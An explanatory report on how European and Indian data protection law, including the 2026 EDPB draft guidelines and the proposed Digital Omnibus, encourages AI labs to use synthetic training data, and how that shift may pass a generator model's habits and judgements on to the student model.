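# How privacy law pushes AI labs toward synthetic training data, and what that does to alignment

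## What is synthetic training data, and what does alignment mean here?

Synthetic training data is material written or rewritten by an AI model and used to train a model. For language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it is mostly text: paraphrased web pages, invented textbook chapters, worked answers to questions, and scores for other answers. The model that writes the data is called the generator, and the model trained on it is called the student. Developers use synthetic data partly because of cost, the limited supply of good human writing, and privacy law. Text by real people contains many facts about them and others, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) impose duties on anyone who collects those facts. But a student trained on a generator's output may also take on the generator's tendencies, so choosing data for legal reasons can change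 how a model behaves.

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use that data. A legal basis is a legally valid reason for using the data, such as the person's consent.

"Identifiable" has a broad meaning. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where EU privacy regulators agree on common guidance, published two relevant drafts in July 2026. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a person is identifiable, even without a name, if another party could distinguish them from others, by means that party is reasonably likely to use, and could then treat them differently.

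In an invented post on an epilepsy forum, a woman who calls herself marit72 writes that she drives a school bus in a small town. Since her doctor raised her dose of lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, she has seen double for an hour every morning. She hasn't told her employer, and she would "rather squint than sit at home". A small town has few school bus drivers, and a colleague or a parent could work out who she is, so the post is very likely personal data. It also reveals something about her health. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that European law generally prohibits processing such information without explicit consent or another narrow ground. The law firm Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) reports that, in the view of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), she did not consent by posting in public. Under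 the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a lab that hires a contractor to copy the forum will generally still be the controller, because the lab decides what to collect and why.

### The stages of training, and where people's data comes in

Developers train a language model in stages. The longest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in text. This involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which is fluent but not yet much use as an assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George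 W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law.

Most pre-training text comes from the web, where automated programs copy public pages, including forums. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) trace how personal information travels from a website to a web archive, then into a cleaned dataset and finally into a model in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. They audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, and found credit card numbers, passport numbers and an estimated minimum of 136,000 images of people's CVs. The collection's makers had run a tool to blur faces, but the researchers estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces.

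Those counts come from images and wouldn't carry over to a text collection, but text reaches a dataset by the same route, and copies made along the way can outlast the original. CommonPool draws on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022. Hong and colleagues also describe a person who found their own medical records in an earlier dataset, LAION-5B, and asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the records was responsible. If marit72 deletes her post tomorrow, the archived copy will remain. Developers can also license archives that crawlers don't reach, such as a publisher's back issues or a forum's complete database.

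The next stage is mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pre-training and the later stages that uses less data than pre-training but more than the later stages, and usually more specialised data such as code or mathematics. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers use it to raise the quality of the data and to lengthen the passages a model can handle at once. Olmo 3 is a family of models whose developers, led by the Allen Institute for AI, published all the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of pre-training, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training on mathematics, code and general knowledge. A lab that wanted a better medical model would probably add clinical text during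 mid-training, and a licensed archive of case notes would be an obvious source.

Fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers supply prompts with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Users' chats can provide realistic prompts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a Stanford analysis of six US developers' privacy policies, found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and that the chats may include health data and uploaded files. So marit72's information could enter the training data a second time if she asked a chatbot about her eyes.

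In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and an algorithm strengthens the tendencies that led to high-scoring ones. A computer can score some answers by checking a sum or running code, but for most other questions developers have relied on people to compare two answers and mark the better one. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns to predict people's choices and supplies the scores. Labs often buy the ratings from data companies, and Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The process involves personal data because the conversation being rated may be a real user's, and each rating records the judgement of a worker whom at least the data company can identify.

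### One forum post through five kinds of synthetic data

Synthetic data can replace human material at each of these stages, but the term covers very different kinds of text. They differ in how much they draw on real data.

Rewriting stays closest to the source. The developer gives the generator a real document and an instruction, and trains the student on the result. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two instructions, one for rewriting the document in clear, well-structured, Wikipedia-style English and one for presenting the same information as a question-and-answer conversation. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the instruction, the generator and the source documents, and tested each configuration by training a new model on 21 billion tokens. It then used the best configuration to build a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

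Rewritten under the Wikipedia instruction, marit72's post might say that lamotrigine can cause temporary double vision, particularly after an increase in dose, and that patients who drive should consult a doctor. This version keeps the drug, the symptom and the timing, but drops the username and the remark about squinting. It also adds the advice to consult a doctor, which she never wrote. A rewrite under the question-and-answer instruction might well keep the bus and the town too, since that instruction doesn't require the generator to remove them. *RefineX* (2025) treats additions like the doctor's advice as a risk of unrestricted rewriting, and its own system can only delete text, which limits how much of a model's bias gets in.

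Developers can also prompt a model to rewrite text so that it removes private details and keeps the rest. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a test of this method on more than 20,000 sentences with planted details in 108 categories, such as driving-licence numbers. The model removed 99% of the details, against 53% for a commercial service built from specialised detectors. Roughly a fifth of the numbers it changed were harmless (a precision of 0.80). That's a good result, but the test was fairly narrow. Most of the planted details were strings of digits, and marit72's post contains nothing like that. The combination of a job, a town and a symptom identifies her.

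How much private information leaks also depends heavily on the generator. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) compared plain rewriting of clinical records with rewriting under an instruction to protect privacy. The privacy instruction cut leakage scores by more than half with GPT-5.5 as the generator, but by a fifth or less with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

Imitating a private dataset produces text that is a step further from the individual. A hospital or a login-only forum may want new records that resemble the old ones as a group without copying any of them. A developer trains a generator on the real records, or puts a few into the prompt, and collects what it writes. Some methods fall in between. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* uses one prompt to get a short summary that keeps diagnoses, treatments and medications, and another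 to rebuild a complete, realistic record. For marit72, the epilepsy, the drug and perhaps the double vision would stay, and the generator would invent a new job and a new town.

Replacing a person's details with invented ones doesn't guarantee that nobody can identify her. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) matched medical records to their originals after a data-synthesis method had supposedly sanitised them. In one example, the revealing detail was a woman's habit of breaking off mid-sentence. A driver who would rather squint than stay at home is just as distinctive. Some developers add differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change an algorithm's output.

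Distillation needs no real document at all. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to a list of prompts and trains a student to give the same answers. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples. Lambert separates this loose, now common sense of the word from an older technical one, in which the student learns from the generator's probabilities and not only from its words. For a prompt $s$ and an answer made of tokens $u_1, \dots, u_J$, training then minimises

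$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k} q(k \mid s, u_{<j})\,\log p(k \mid s, u_{<j})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the generator assigns to token $k$ at position $j$, given everything before it, and $p$ is the student's probability for the same token. The penalty is large wherever the student gives a low probability to a token that the generator rates as likely. Training on finished answers is the cruder version: at each position only the token that the generator actually wrote counts, and the loss shrinks to $-\sum_j \log p(u_j \mid s, u_{<j})$. In neither version does any term separate what the generator knows from how it tends to behave. The student gets both.

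If the prompt is a general question about lamotrigine and double vision, nothing from marit72's post reaches the student unless the post was in the generator's own training data and the generator repeats part of it. This is plausible. Barbero and Gu (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that open models readily reproduce data from their later training stages, and they suggest that distillation amounts to indirect training on the generator's original dataset. The generator writes the whole answer. Doctors might differ on how hard to press a woman with double vision to stop driving children to school or to tell her employer, but the student learns one generator's approach, possibly from thousands of examples.

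A developer can also do without real questions and ask a model for text on a topic or in the voice of an invented persona. A prompt in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), for example, gives the generator a grammatical pattern, a genre, a sub-genre and a list of words, and asks for a natural text that fits them all. If a developer asks for a forum post by a bus driver with a side effect, the generator will invent the driver and produce a composite of how such people talk in its training data. Jiang and colleagues point out that repeated sampling from one model favours the patterns that were most frequent in its training data, so the thousandth invented driver may sound a lot like the first.

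Model-written ratings contain hardly any text. The generator compares two answers and picks one, as a paid worker would in RLHF. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes a growing reliance on this method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, from the lab Anthropic. Much of the appeal is the low price. Lambert estimates that a human rating costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. He also calls human ratings "high-noise and low-bias" and model ratings the reverse. Human raters contradict one another, while a model tends to make the same mistake every time. If the generator always prefers the answer that tells marit72 to stop driving, the student will learn to give that answer, even if it never receives any of her words.

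### Alignment and the generator's share

The less personal data these texts contain, the more of their content tends to come from the generator. A rewritten post is still mostly its original author's, with a new tone and a line of advice, while a rating is entirely the generator's judgement. There are exceptions, since a heavy-handed rewrite can change a great deal, but the tendency means that the kinds of synthetic data with the least personal data may matter most for alignment.

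In this report, a model is aligned if it has the aims and dispositions its developers intend. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) uses a similar concept, "intent alignment", which means that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants it to do. Bengio and colleagues define alignment more broadly, in terms of human intentions, values or norms, with the context determining whose. The developer-centred definition leaves aside whether the developers' aims are good, but it provides a fixed standard for comparison. For example, if a lab wanted a model that answers questions about medication plainly, and the model sends everybody to the doctor instead, the lab has a small alignment problem whether or not the advice is good.

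According to *You Are What You Eat*, most current alignment methods shape a model's training data and so program its behaviour only indirectly. When a generator writes that data, the trained model could inherit or amplify the generator's traits, or the generator's influence could become hard to trace.

Inheritance happens when a student picks up its generator's preferences, opinions or dispositions. Anyone who reads the rewritten posts can see one example, the line about consulting a doctor. Inheritance is harder to detect in subliminal learning, where a trait passes through data whose content has nothing to do with it.

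Amplification concerns quirks, which are stable habits that nobody intended. A model trained on synthetic data may later generate the training data for another model. If one generator adds a line of advice to every tenth post, that line might appear in every second post a few models later, or it might disappear.

Traceability depends on provenance, the record of where data came from, who or what made it, and on what terms. Suppose marit72 asks a lab what happened to her post, and an engineer there wants to know why the lab's model lectures bus drivers. Both need to know which documents went into which generator and where that generator's output went.

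## How does European data protection law make synthetic data attractive?

Under the GDPR, a lab can train on someone's words without that person's consent if one of the regulation's five other legal bases applies. Consent is rarely practical for text from the web. A lab that copies marit72's forum has no relationship with her and probably couldn't find her to ask. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB concludes that consent "would most probably not be an applicable legal basis". The EDPB also doesn't treat the absence of robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should leave alone, as permission from the people who write on a site.

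The remaining legal basis is legitimate interest, which lets an organisation use personal data without asking for consent if it has a lawful aim, needs the data for that aim, and people's rights don't outweigh that aim. Private developers of generative AI often rely on it already, and the EDPB thinks the other bases are generally less likely to apply to them.

European law can allow a lab to train on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, but the lab must argue the conditions case by case and takes on further duties once it holds the data. These burdens give labs a reason to use synthetic data. Under the GDPR, a company without a valid legal basis also risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

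### The three conditions of legitimate interest

A lab has to meet all three conditions. The EDPB set out how they apply to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, and the draft guidelines apply the same test to scraping.

The lab first needs a legitimate aim, which must be lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. A serious lab would rarely fail to meet this requirement. The Opinion's examples include developing a chatbot that assists users and a system that detects fraud. If a lab building a general-purpose model doesn't know how people will use it, the EDPB recommends describing the objective more broadly, such as whether it is commercial or scientific.

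Necessity is harder to show. The lab has to ask whether using the personal data would achieve its aim, and whether an equally effective method would intrude less on people. The EDPB mainly suggests collecting less data, by choosing sources narrowly instead of copying a wide part of the internet. It adds that using synthetic data may also intrude less, as may using pseudonymised data, in which codes or placeholders replace names and other direct identifiers.

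A lot depends on whether synthetic data is "equally effective". For pre-training, a lab can make a strong argument that it isn't, because no generator could write anything unless some model had first learned from human text. That argument is weaker for a lab that wants ten thousand questions about drug side effects to fine-tune a medical assistant. A generator can write those questions, and the lab would need some reason to think they work less well than ones real people asked.

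The case that human text is necessary also weakens as generators improve. Whenever researchers, including some at the labs, show that a model trained on synthetic text performs as well as one trained on human text, they give regulators an argument that the human text wasn't necessary. The EDPB doesn't discuss this consequence or explain how to measure effectiveness. A synthetic dataset might lead to the same benchmark scores as a human one but contain a much narrower range of voices, and it's unclear whether a regulator would call it equally effective.

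The third condition is a balancing test, in which the lab weighs its aim against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The EDPB includes their control over their own information and the risk that feeling watched will make them censor themselves. It also includes the risk that someone could use a model to identify people who meant to write anonymously, which is marit72's situation. Private details count more heavily against the lab than trivial ones. Large-scale collection also counts against it, particularly because a lab can't easily delete personal data from a trained model.

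People's reasonable expectations matter too. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB considers that people who make a post public are more likely to expect others to process it, though not for every purpose. In one of its examples, users of a content-sharing platform can reasonably expect developers to train on their uploads because nothing prohibits scraping and the operator tells them it may happen. In another, users can't reasonably expect this because the operator blocks crawlers and states that it doesn't allow AI development with their data.

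Two more examples show the outcome of the test as a whole. In the first, an organisation that gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and takes no extra measures to protect the recordings or limit misuse, can't rely on legitimate interest. In the second, which passes, the developer of a text generator uses only freely accessible pages that people have manifestly made public, and leaves out copyrighted work if the rights holders have objected to text and data mining. The developer also limits how much the model memorises and repeats, restricts problematic outputs, helps people exercise their rights where it can identify them, and lists its sources in a public privacy policy. Even for this developer, the EDPB says only that the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

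That developer uses no synthetic data, so a lab can apparently pass the balancing test on human text alone, though the example doesn't address necessity. When the balance goes against a lab, it can add safeguards, such as skipping pages behind a login, limiting collection to certain years, publishing the list of scraped sites, or letting people opt out before collection starts. The EDPB mentions synthetic data under necessity and under a separate principle called data minimisation, but doesn't list it among these extra safeguards.

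### Before and after a lab copies a page

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, whatever its legal basis. According to the EDPB, this doesn't prohibit training on large volumes of data, but a lab has to assess what it needs before it starts scraping.

The first item on the EDPB's list for that stage is to consider using synthetic data in place of personal data. If the lab still wants to scrape, it should define precise criteria for what it collects and make an inventory of the data. It should filter out categories it doesn't need, such as bank transactions or locations, and avoid sites that inherently contain unneeded data, like social networks used mainly by minors. It should also leave out sites that use robots.txt or a CAPTCHA to clearly oppose scraping.

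During and after collection, the lab should run filters that detect personal data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers and social security numbers. Where feasible, it should replace some or all of the real data with synthetic data, and anonymise or pseudonymise personal data.

A format filter would find nothing in marit72's post. A rewriting model might do better, but the lab has already copied and stored her words by the time the model runs, and the lab needed a legal basis to do so. Replacing her words afterwards reduces the number of people and systems that handle the original, but it doesn't undo the collection.

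The legal advantage is therefore larger for synthetic data that requires no new scraping, such as a stronger model's answers to general questions or posts by invented bus drivers. The guidelines concern privacy, and the EDPB doesn't consider what a student might learn from the generator. But a lab that followed its first suggestion as far as possible would end up with training data that depends heavily on another model's habits. (That generator presumably learned from scraped pages itself, so whether the output is free of legal obligations is a separate question.)

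A lab that collects real people's data from sources other than the people themselves must also normally tell them, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB describes a developer that gathers up to twenty years of forum and social media posts, without direct identifiers, from perhaps millions of people. Instead of contacting each person, that developer may publish a notice on its website and take protective measures, such as excluding pages where people are directly identifiable. In another example, a developer that wants to fine-tune a model on two years of discussion in a closed group must inform each of the 5,000 members, whose full names and email addresses are in the data.

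The second case is probably more important for synthetic data. Labs want small, recent, specialised collections for fine-tuning, and the exemption is hardest to use for these. A lab can afford to write to 5,000 people, but some of them will object, and a generator can imitate the group's jargon without the lab having to write to anyone. But if the lab puts the group's real messages into the prompt, it is still processing their data.

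The law also requires personal data to be accurate. The EDPB recommends that labs use reliable sources such as government registries, record when they scraped each item, and spot-check random samples. These measures are hard to apply to a forum full of half-remembered doses and secondhand diagnoses.

### Health data and the search-engine argument

The general ban on processing health data also covers political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. To process any of these, a lab needs one of the ban's exceptions as well as a legitimate interest. One exception covers information that the person has manifestly made public. A lab might try to use this exception for marit72's post, since she published it herself. But she used a username and hadn't told her employer, so it's doubtful that she meant to make her epilepsy public as a fact about herself.

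Labs that scrape widely will inevitably collect some sensitive data, and often can't tell until they already have it. To address this, the EDPB borrows an argument from *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines at the Court of Justice of the EU. The Court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within its operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator has to act when a person asks about results that appear under their name, but doesn't have to check every page in advance.

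The EDPB thinks that similar reasoning can apply to AI training if four conditions hold. The scraping must resemble, in relevant ways, what a search engine does. The sensitive data must be incidental, meaning the lab didn't want it and tried to avoid it. It must be difficult or impossible to determine how much sensitive data the collection contains. And the lab must take measures to stop the data from spreading.

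Those measures continue for as long as the model is in use. Before collection, the lab filters out sensitive categories of data and sites that contain a lot of it. After collection, it deletes any sensitive data as soon as it finds it, or when someone makes a plausible request. During development, it tests whether attackers can extract such data from the model and adds filters to the system's output. Once the system is running, the lab monitors the output and updates the filters if sensitive data gets through.

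It isn't clear that a language model is enough like a search engine for the ruling to apply. Both depend on crawling the web without looking for anyone in particular. But an operator can remove a search result, while a model may have absorbed the information into billions of numerical settings. The EDPB leaves the comparison to case-by-case analysis and warns that the ruling is not a general exemption.

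The argument looks weak for marit72's forum in any case. A lab that chooses an epilepsy forum to improve its medical model is collecting health data on purpose. A lab that picks up the forum in a broad crawl could call the data incidental, but it would have to explain why its filters missed a site devoted to a medical condition. The law therefore gives labs a much stronger reason to prefer synthetic data for medicine than for recipes or film reviews.

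### Guidance to consider synthetic data is not a duty to use it

The GDPR is binding but never mentions synthetic data, and the guidelines are the EDPB's interpretation of the regulation. A lab that considered synthetic data, found it inadequate and recorded its reasons would have followed the advice to "consider" it. The instruction to replace real data applies only where that is feasible, and the discussion of necessity mentions synthetic data only as something that "may be" less intrusive. The guidance still matters in practice, because the regulators who agreed on it also enforce the GDPR, and because a lab must be able to demonstrate compliance, which would be difficult without any record of having looked at the alternative.

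The text is also still a draft. The EDPB took comments on it from 8 July to 30 October 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version by early December. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026) predicts that large changes are unlikely, though small and important ones are possible. The draft covers only private organisations that scrape outside sources to train generative AI, so it doesn't apply to a lab's use of its own customers' chats, which is still subject to the GDPR.

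Critics disagree about how the EDPB should change its position. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, used the consultation to ask it to go further. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the EDPB for admitting important limits without always adjusting its requirements to them. For instance, the EDPB acknowledges that a lab may not know what it has collected and that a model can't easily unlearn what it has learned.

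This is a fair point, and it helps explain the appeal of synthetic data. A lab that can't reliably recognise sensitive posts can't be sure of meeting a duty to remove them, but it has nothing to remove if it never collects them.

### How the Digital Omnibus could weaken the incentive

These rules could change while the guidelines are still in draft. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes a new provision that would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. The necessity and balancing tests would still apply, and people would get an unconditional right to object.

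The Commission's proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. The Council was hostile at first. In written comments from March 2026, Latvia objected that special rules for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies (Council of the EU, 2026). A compromise draft in April dropped the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. This made the governments stricter than the regulators. In February, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had supported the idea on condition that the law included safeguards, as Agence Europe also reported.

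By September the Council's draft mentioned legitimate interest for AI only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) objected that a recital wouldn't give businesses enough certainty and that countries might interpret it differently. On 21 October the Council agreed its negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), which restored the article as Article 88bis.

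Under the new text, as Cornelißen (2026) summarises it in *Daten-Omnibus*, an organisation could process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The training set could contain sensitive data only as a residue that nobody collected on purpose. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The EDPB derives something close to this by analogy with the search-engine case, but the new text would write it into law.

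The right to object looks weaker than in the Commission's version. Under the current Article 21, a person normally has to give reasons related to their own situation, and the organisation can refuse if it shows compelling grounds.

How much Article 88bis would weaken the case for synthetic data depends on which parts of the test it settles. Cornelißen argues that the balancing test survives because it is part of the legal basis itself. By the same logic, the necessity requirement should survive too, and a regulator could still ask why a lab couldn't use synthetic data instead. The clause would then mostly confirm that AI development is a legitimate aim, which is the condition labs already meet most easily. That would still help labs, because, as Cornelißen notes, training on this basis has been legally contested.

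The privacy organisation noyb reads the same article very differently. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the law would automatically assume that a company's interest overrides people's rights whenever the processing happens in the context of AI. The permission would cover people who were never an AI company's customers, and chats or posts from decades ago. noyb also dismisses the safeguards, because the right to object and the duty to take technical and organisational measures already apply to any processing. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls the result a "digital expropriation of Europeans". If noyb is right, a lab would seldom have to defend its choice of human text, and much of the legal reason to prefer synthetic data would disappear. The minimisation principle would presumably remain, but it is a much weaker reason on its own.

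Cornelißen's reading seems more natural, because the clause refers back to the existing legal basis and its conditions. But noyb's concern about how companies would use the clause is reasonable, since a balancing test may not restrain them much if the lawmaker has already signalled the answer.

Another change could matter almost as much. The Council kept the definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, but added an article on pseudonymisation. As Cornelißen explains it, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party who can't identify the people behind it. A lab could then buy a pseudonymised archive and train on real human writing with few privacy duties, so such archives would compete directly with synthetic data. This probably wouldn't work for marit72's post, because someone could still identify her from the bus, the town and the double vision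 after the seller had removed her username.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). Germany's reported objections were not about AI training, so not all three countries can be counted as defenders of privacy. According to Rudl, Germany wanted the Commission to assess the package's effects beforehand, and thought websites should have to wait only three months, rather than four, before asking again about cookies. Cornelißen adds that the German government considered the protection of trade secrets too weak. The reasons for the Austrian and Estonian votes are less clear.

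Germany's position has caused some confusion. noyb writes that the Council approved the text with German support. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, an investigation for the campaign group LobbyControl, says Germany and Ireland backed the technology companies' lobbying campaign. These accounts may be compatible with Germany's vote against the package if it favoured looser rules on AI but had other reasons for voting no.

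Supporters mainly cite lower costs and greater legal certainty. Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whose country held the Council's presidency, said that the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", as quoted by White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The think tank CERRE assessed the Commission's earlier version of the clause in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026). It considers the clause a gain because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back European AI development, although other parts of the package might bring new uncertainty. noyb replies that most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to benefit, and that the advantage would go to large American firms that have collected data for decades.

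For now the existing rules apply. Parliament has to settle its own position before it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission, and Cornelißen expects that in February 2027. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Ströbele Romero (2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart at the beginning of October. Any part of the text could change in the negotiations, so a lab choosing training data this winter has to plan for the current test without knowing how long it will last.

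## How does India's data protection act differ?

India's law has no equivalent of legitimate interest, the legal basis that private AI developers in Europe often use. Under *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, an organisation may use personal data only with the person's consent or for one of nine "certain legitimate uses", and training an AI model isn't among them. But the Act doesn't apply to information that people have made public about themselves, which European law still protects. Labs therefore have almost no incentive to replace that information with synthetic data, but a very strong incentive to replace text containing other personal data. Most of this incentive is still to come, because the Act's main duties begin on 13 May 2027.

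The Act applies to processing outside India if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India. This would probably include a foreign lab training a chatbot that people in India can use.

### What a lab has to do to get consent

Most of the nine legitimate uses concern the state, emergencies or employment. In practice, a private lab could try only the first, which covers data that a person volunteers for a stated purpose without objecting to its use. In one of the Act's examples, a customer gives a pharmacy her details and asks it to text her a receipt. In another, someone asks an estate agent to find a flat, and the agent has to stop using the client's details once the client no longer needs help. A person who asks a chatbot about double vision has volunteered the information to get an answer. Training a later model on it looks like a different purpose, so the lab would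 probably need consent.

Consent under the Act must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app whose user agrees to share her phone contacts. Her consent doesn't cover the contacts, because the app doesn't need them to provide telemedicine. A lab that buried training in a chat service's terms would risk the user's consent not covering training either, so asking about training separately would be safer.

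The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* require the notice that goes with a consent request to make sense on its own, itemise the data, and describe the purpose of the processing and the specific services or uses it will enable. Naming specific uses is awkward for a lab training a general-purpose model, which has no fixed use. The notice must also link to a page where people can withdraw consent. In a dispute, the lab has to prove that it gave the notice and obtained consent.

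Withdrawing consent must be about as easy as giving it. When someone withdraws consent, the lab has to stop using their data within a reasonable time, make its contractors stop, and erase the data unless another law requires the lab to keep it. Training that took place before the withdrawal remains lawful. The Act never mentions AI models, so it's unclear whether the lab must do anything about a model already trained on the data. The lab would at least have to leave the person's data out of the next training run, which requires knowing where that data is.

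The Rules delay erasure by requiring an organisation to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, partly so that the government can request them. In the Ministry's example, an e-book shop keeps a customer's order details for a year even if she deletes her account. A lab that trained on chats might likewise have to store them securely long after it stopped needing them.

Children's data is even harder to use, because the lab needs verifiable consent from a parent, and the act treats anyone under eighteen as a child. The lab must check that the supposed parent is an identifiable adult, using identity details it already holds, details the parent volunteers, or a digital token from an authorised body. So it may have to collect more personal data before it can use a teenager's chat about homework. A 2026 government order clarified the consent requirements for children and people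 with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). Many labs would probably find it easier to leave out teenagers' chats and generate synthetic ones.

### Fines and the power to block a service

A lab that trained on personal data without valid consent could face a fine of up to 500 million rupees, or roughly €5 million. A large lab could easily afford this, and the maximum is fixed, whereas the European maximum rises with a company's turnover. The Act allows much larger fines of up to 2 billion rupees for breaking the rules on children's data and up to 2.5 billion for inadequate security. Synthetic data can reduce the risk of both consent and security violations because the lab needs to hold less personal data.

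The central government can also order internet companies to block a service if the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, has fined its provider at least twice and advises blocking it in the public interest. Losing access to India would hurt a big chatbot provider far more than the fine for unlawful training.

### Who made the information public?

Suppose marit72's small town is in Maharashtra. The Act exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, and gives the example of a blogger who reveals personal details on social media while airing her views. Marit72's post seems to fit, so a lab could copy it without asking her and wouldn't have to erase it if she complained.

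When a woman posts about her epilepsy online, it matters under European law whether she meant to make the condition public as a fact about herself. The exemption in India's act depends only on who made the information available. The act also has no stricter rules for medical information, so the same exemption covers posts on an epilepsy forum and posts on a recipe site.

Now suppose a colleague replies, "Isn't this Sunita, who drives the number 4?" The reply is just as public, but Sunita didn't write it. The exemption also covers information that someone else was legally required to publish, such as an entry in a public register, but no law required the colleague to name her. The Act therefore applies to the reply, and the lab would need Sunita's consent or another exemption. The same is true of leaked customer records and the medical records that one person found in the LAION-5B dataset.

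Scraped data is therefore not automatically exempt. A crawler copies both the post and the reply, and the copied text doesn't reliably show who made each fact public. Even for marit72's own post, the Act doesn't explain what happens if she deletes it after a lab has copied it, or whether a post is "publicly available" if readers must first create an account.

Some lawyers read the Act more strictly. IndiaLaw's *Regulating The Machine Mind* argues that training on personal data requires explicit consent and a clear purpose, and cautions against relying on data being "publicly available". This is sensible advice when a colleague's reply discloses someone else's personal data, but it's hard to reconcile with the Act's example of a blogger, whose personal data is exempt because she made it public herself.

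The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee the IT ministry appointed, list the scope of the exemption for training on publicly available personal data among the issues the government hasn't settled. The committee thought some of these issues might need new legislation.

### Does commercial training count as research?

A second exemption could be even broader. The Act doesn't apply to processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics, as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about a specific person and the organisation follows the standards in the Ministry's Rules. These fairly ordinary standards require the organisation to act lawfully, use only the personal data it needs, make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate, secure it, and delete it when the research no longer requires it.

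Neither the Act nor the Rules define research or limit it to non-commercial work. A company could argue that developing a model is research in the ordinary sense of the word, and that training on a million posts involves no decision about any of their authors. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* explain that the research exception in Indian copyright law is restricted to non-commercial use. The company could therefore also argue that Parliament could have written the same restriction into the data protection act but chose not to.

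The argument against this reading is that if every commercial training run counts as research, hardly any AI developer would need consent. The same committee writes that the Act governs the use of personal data to train models without consent, and it gives such use as an example of a transparency failure. Those remarks make little sense if all such training is exempt. IndiaLaw's insistence on explicit consent also supports this argument, but the committee left the scope of the research exemption open.

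A university group that trains a model to study how patients describe side effects would have a good case for the act's research exemption. A company training its next commercial chatbot has a much weaker case, though the wording doesn't rule it out. Even if the company qualified, the exemption's standards would still limit it to the personal data it needs. A regulator could then ask, as in Europe, whether synthetic data would have worked just as well.

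The government can also exempt chosen companies, including startups, from the duties to give notice and to erase data. For five years after the Act's commencement, it can exempt any organisation from any provision. The committee reports that four startups were receiving state support to build Indian foundation models, and they would be natural candidates for exemption. An exempt company would have less legal reason to pay for synthetic data.

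Another exemption matters for the ratings used in reinforcement learning. If an Indian company rates European users' chats under a contract with a foreign lab, the Act exempts it from most duties, including getting consent, but it must still keep the data secure. The lab would still be subject to the GDPR.

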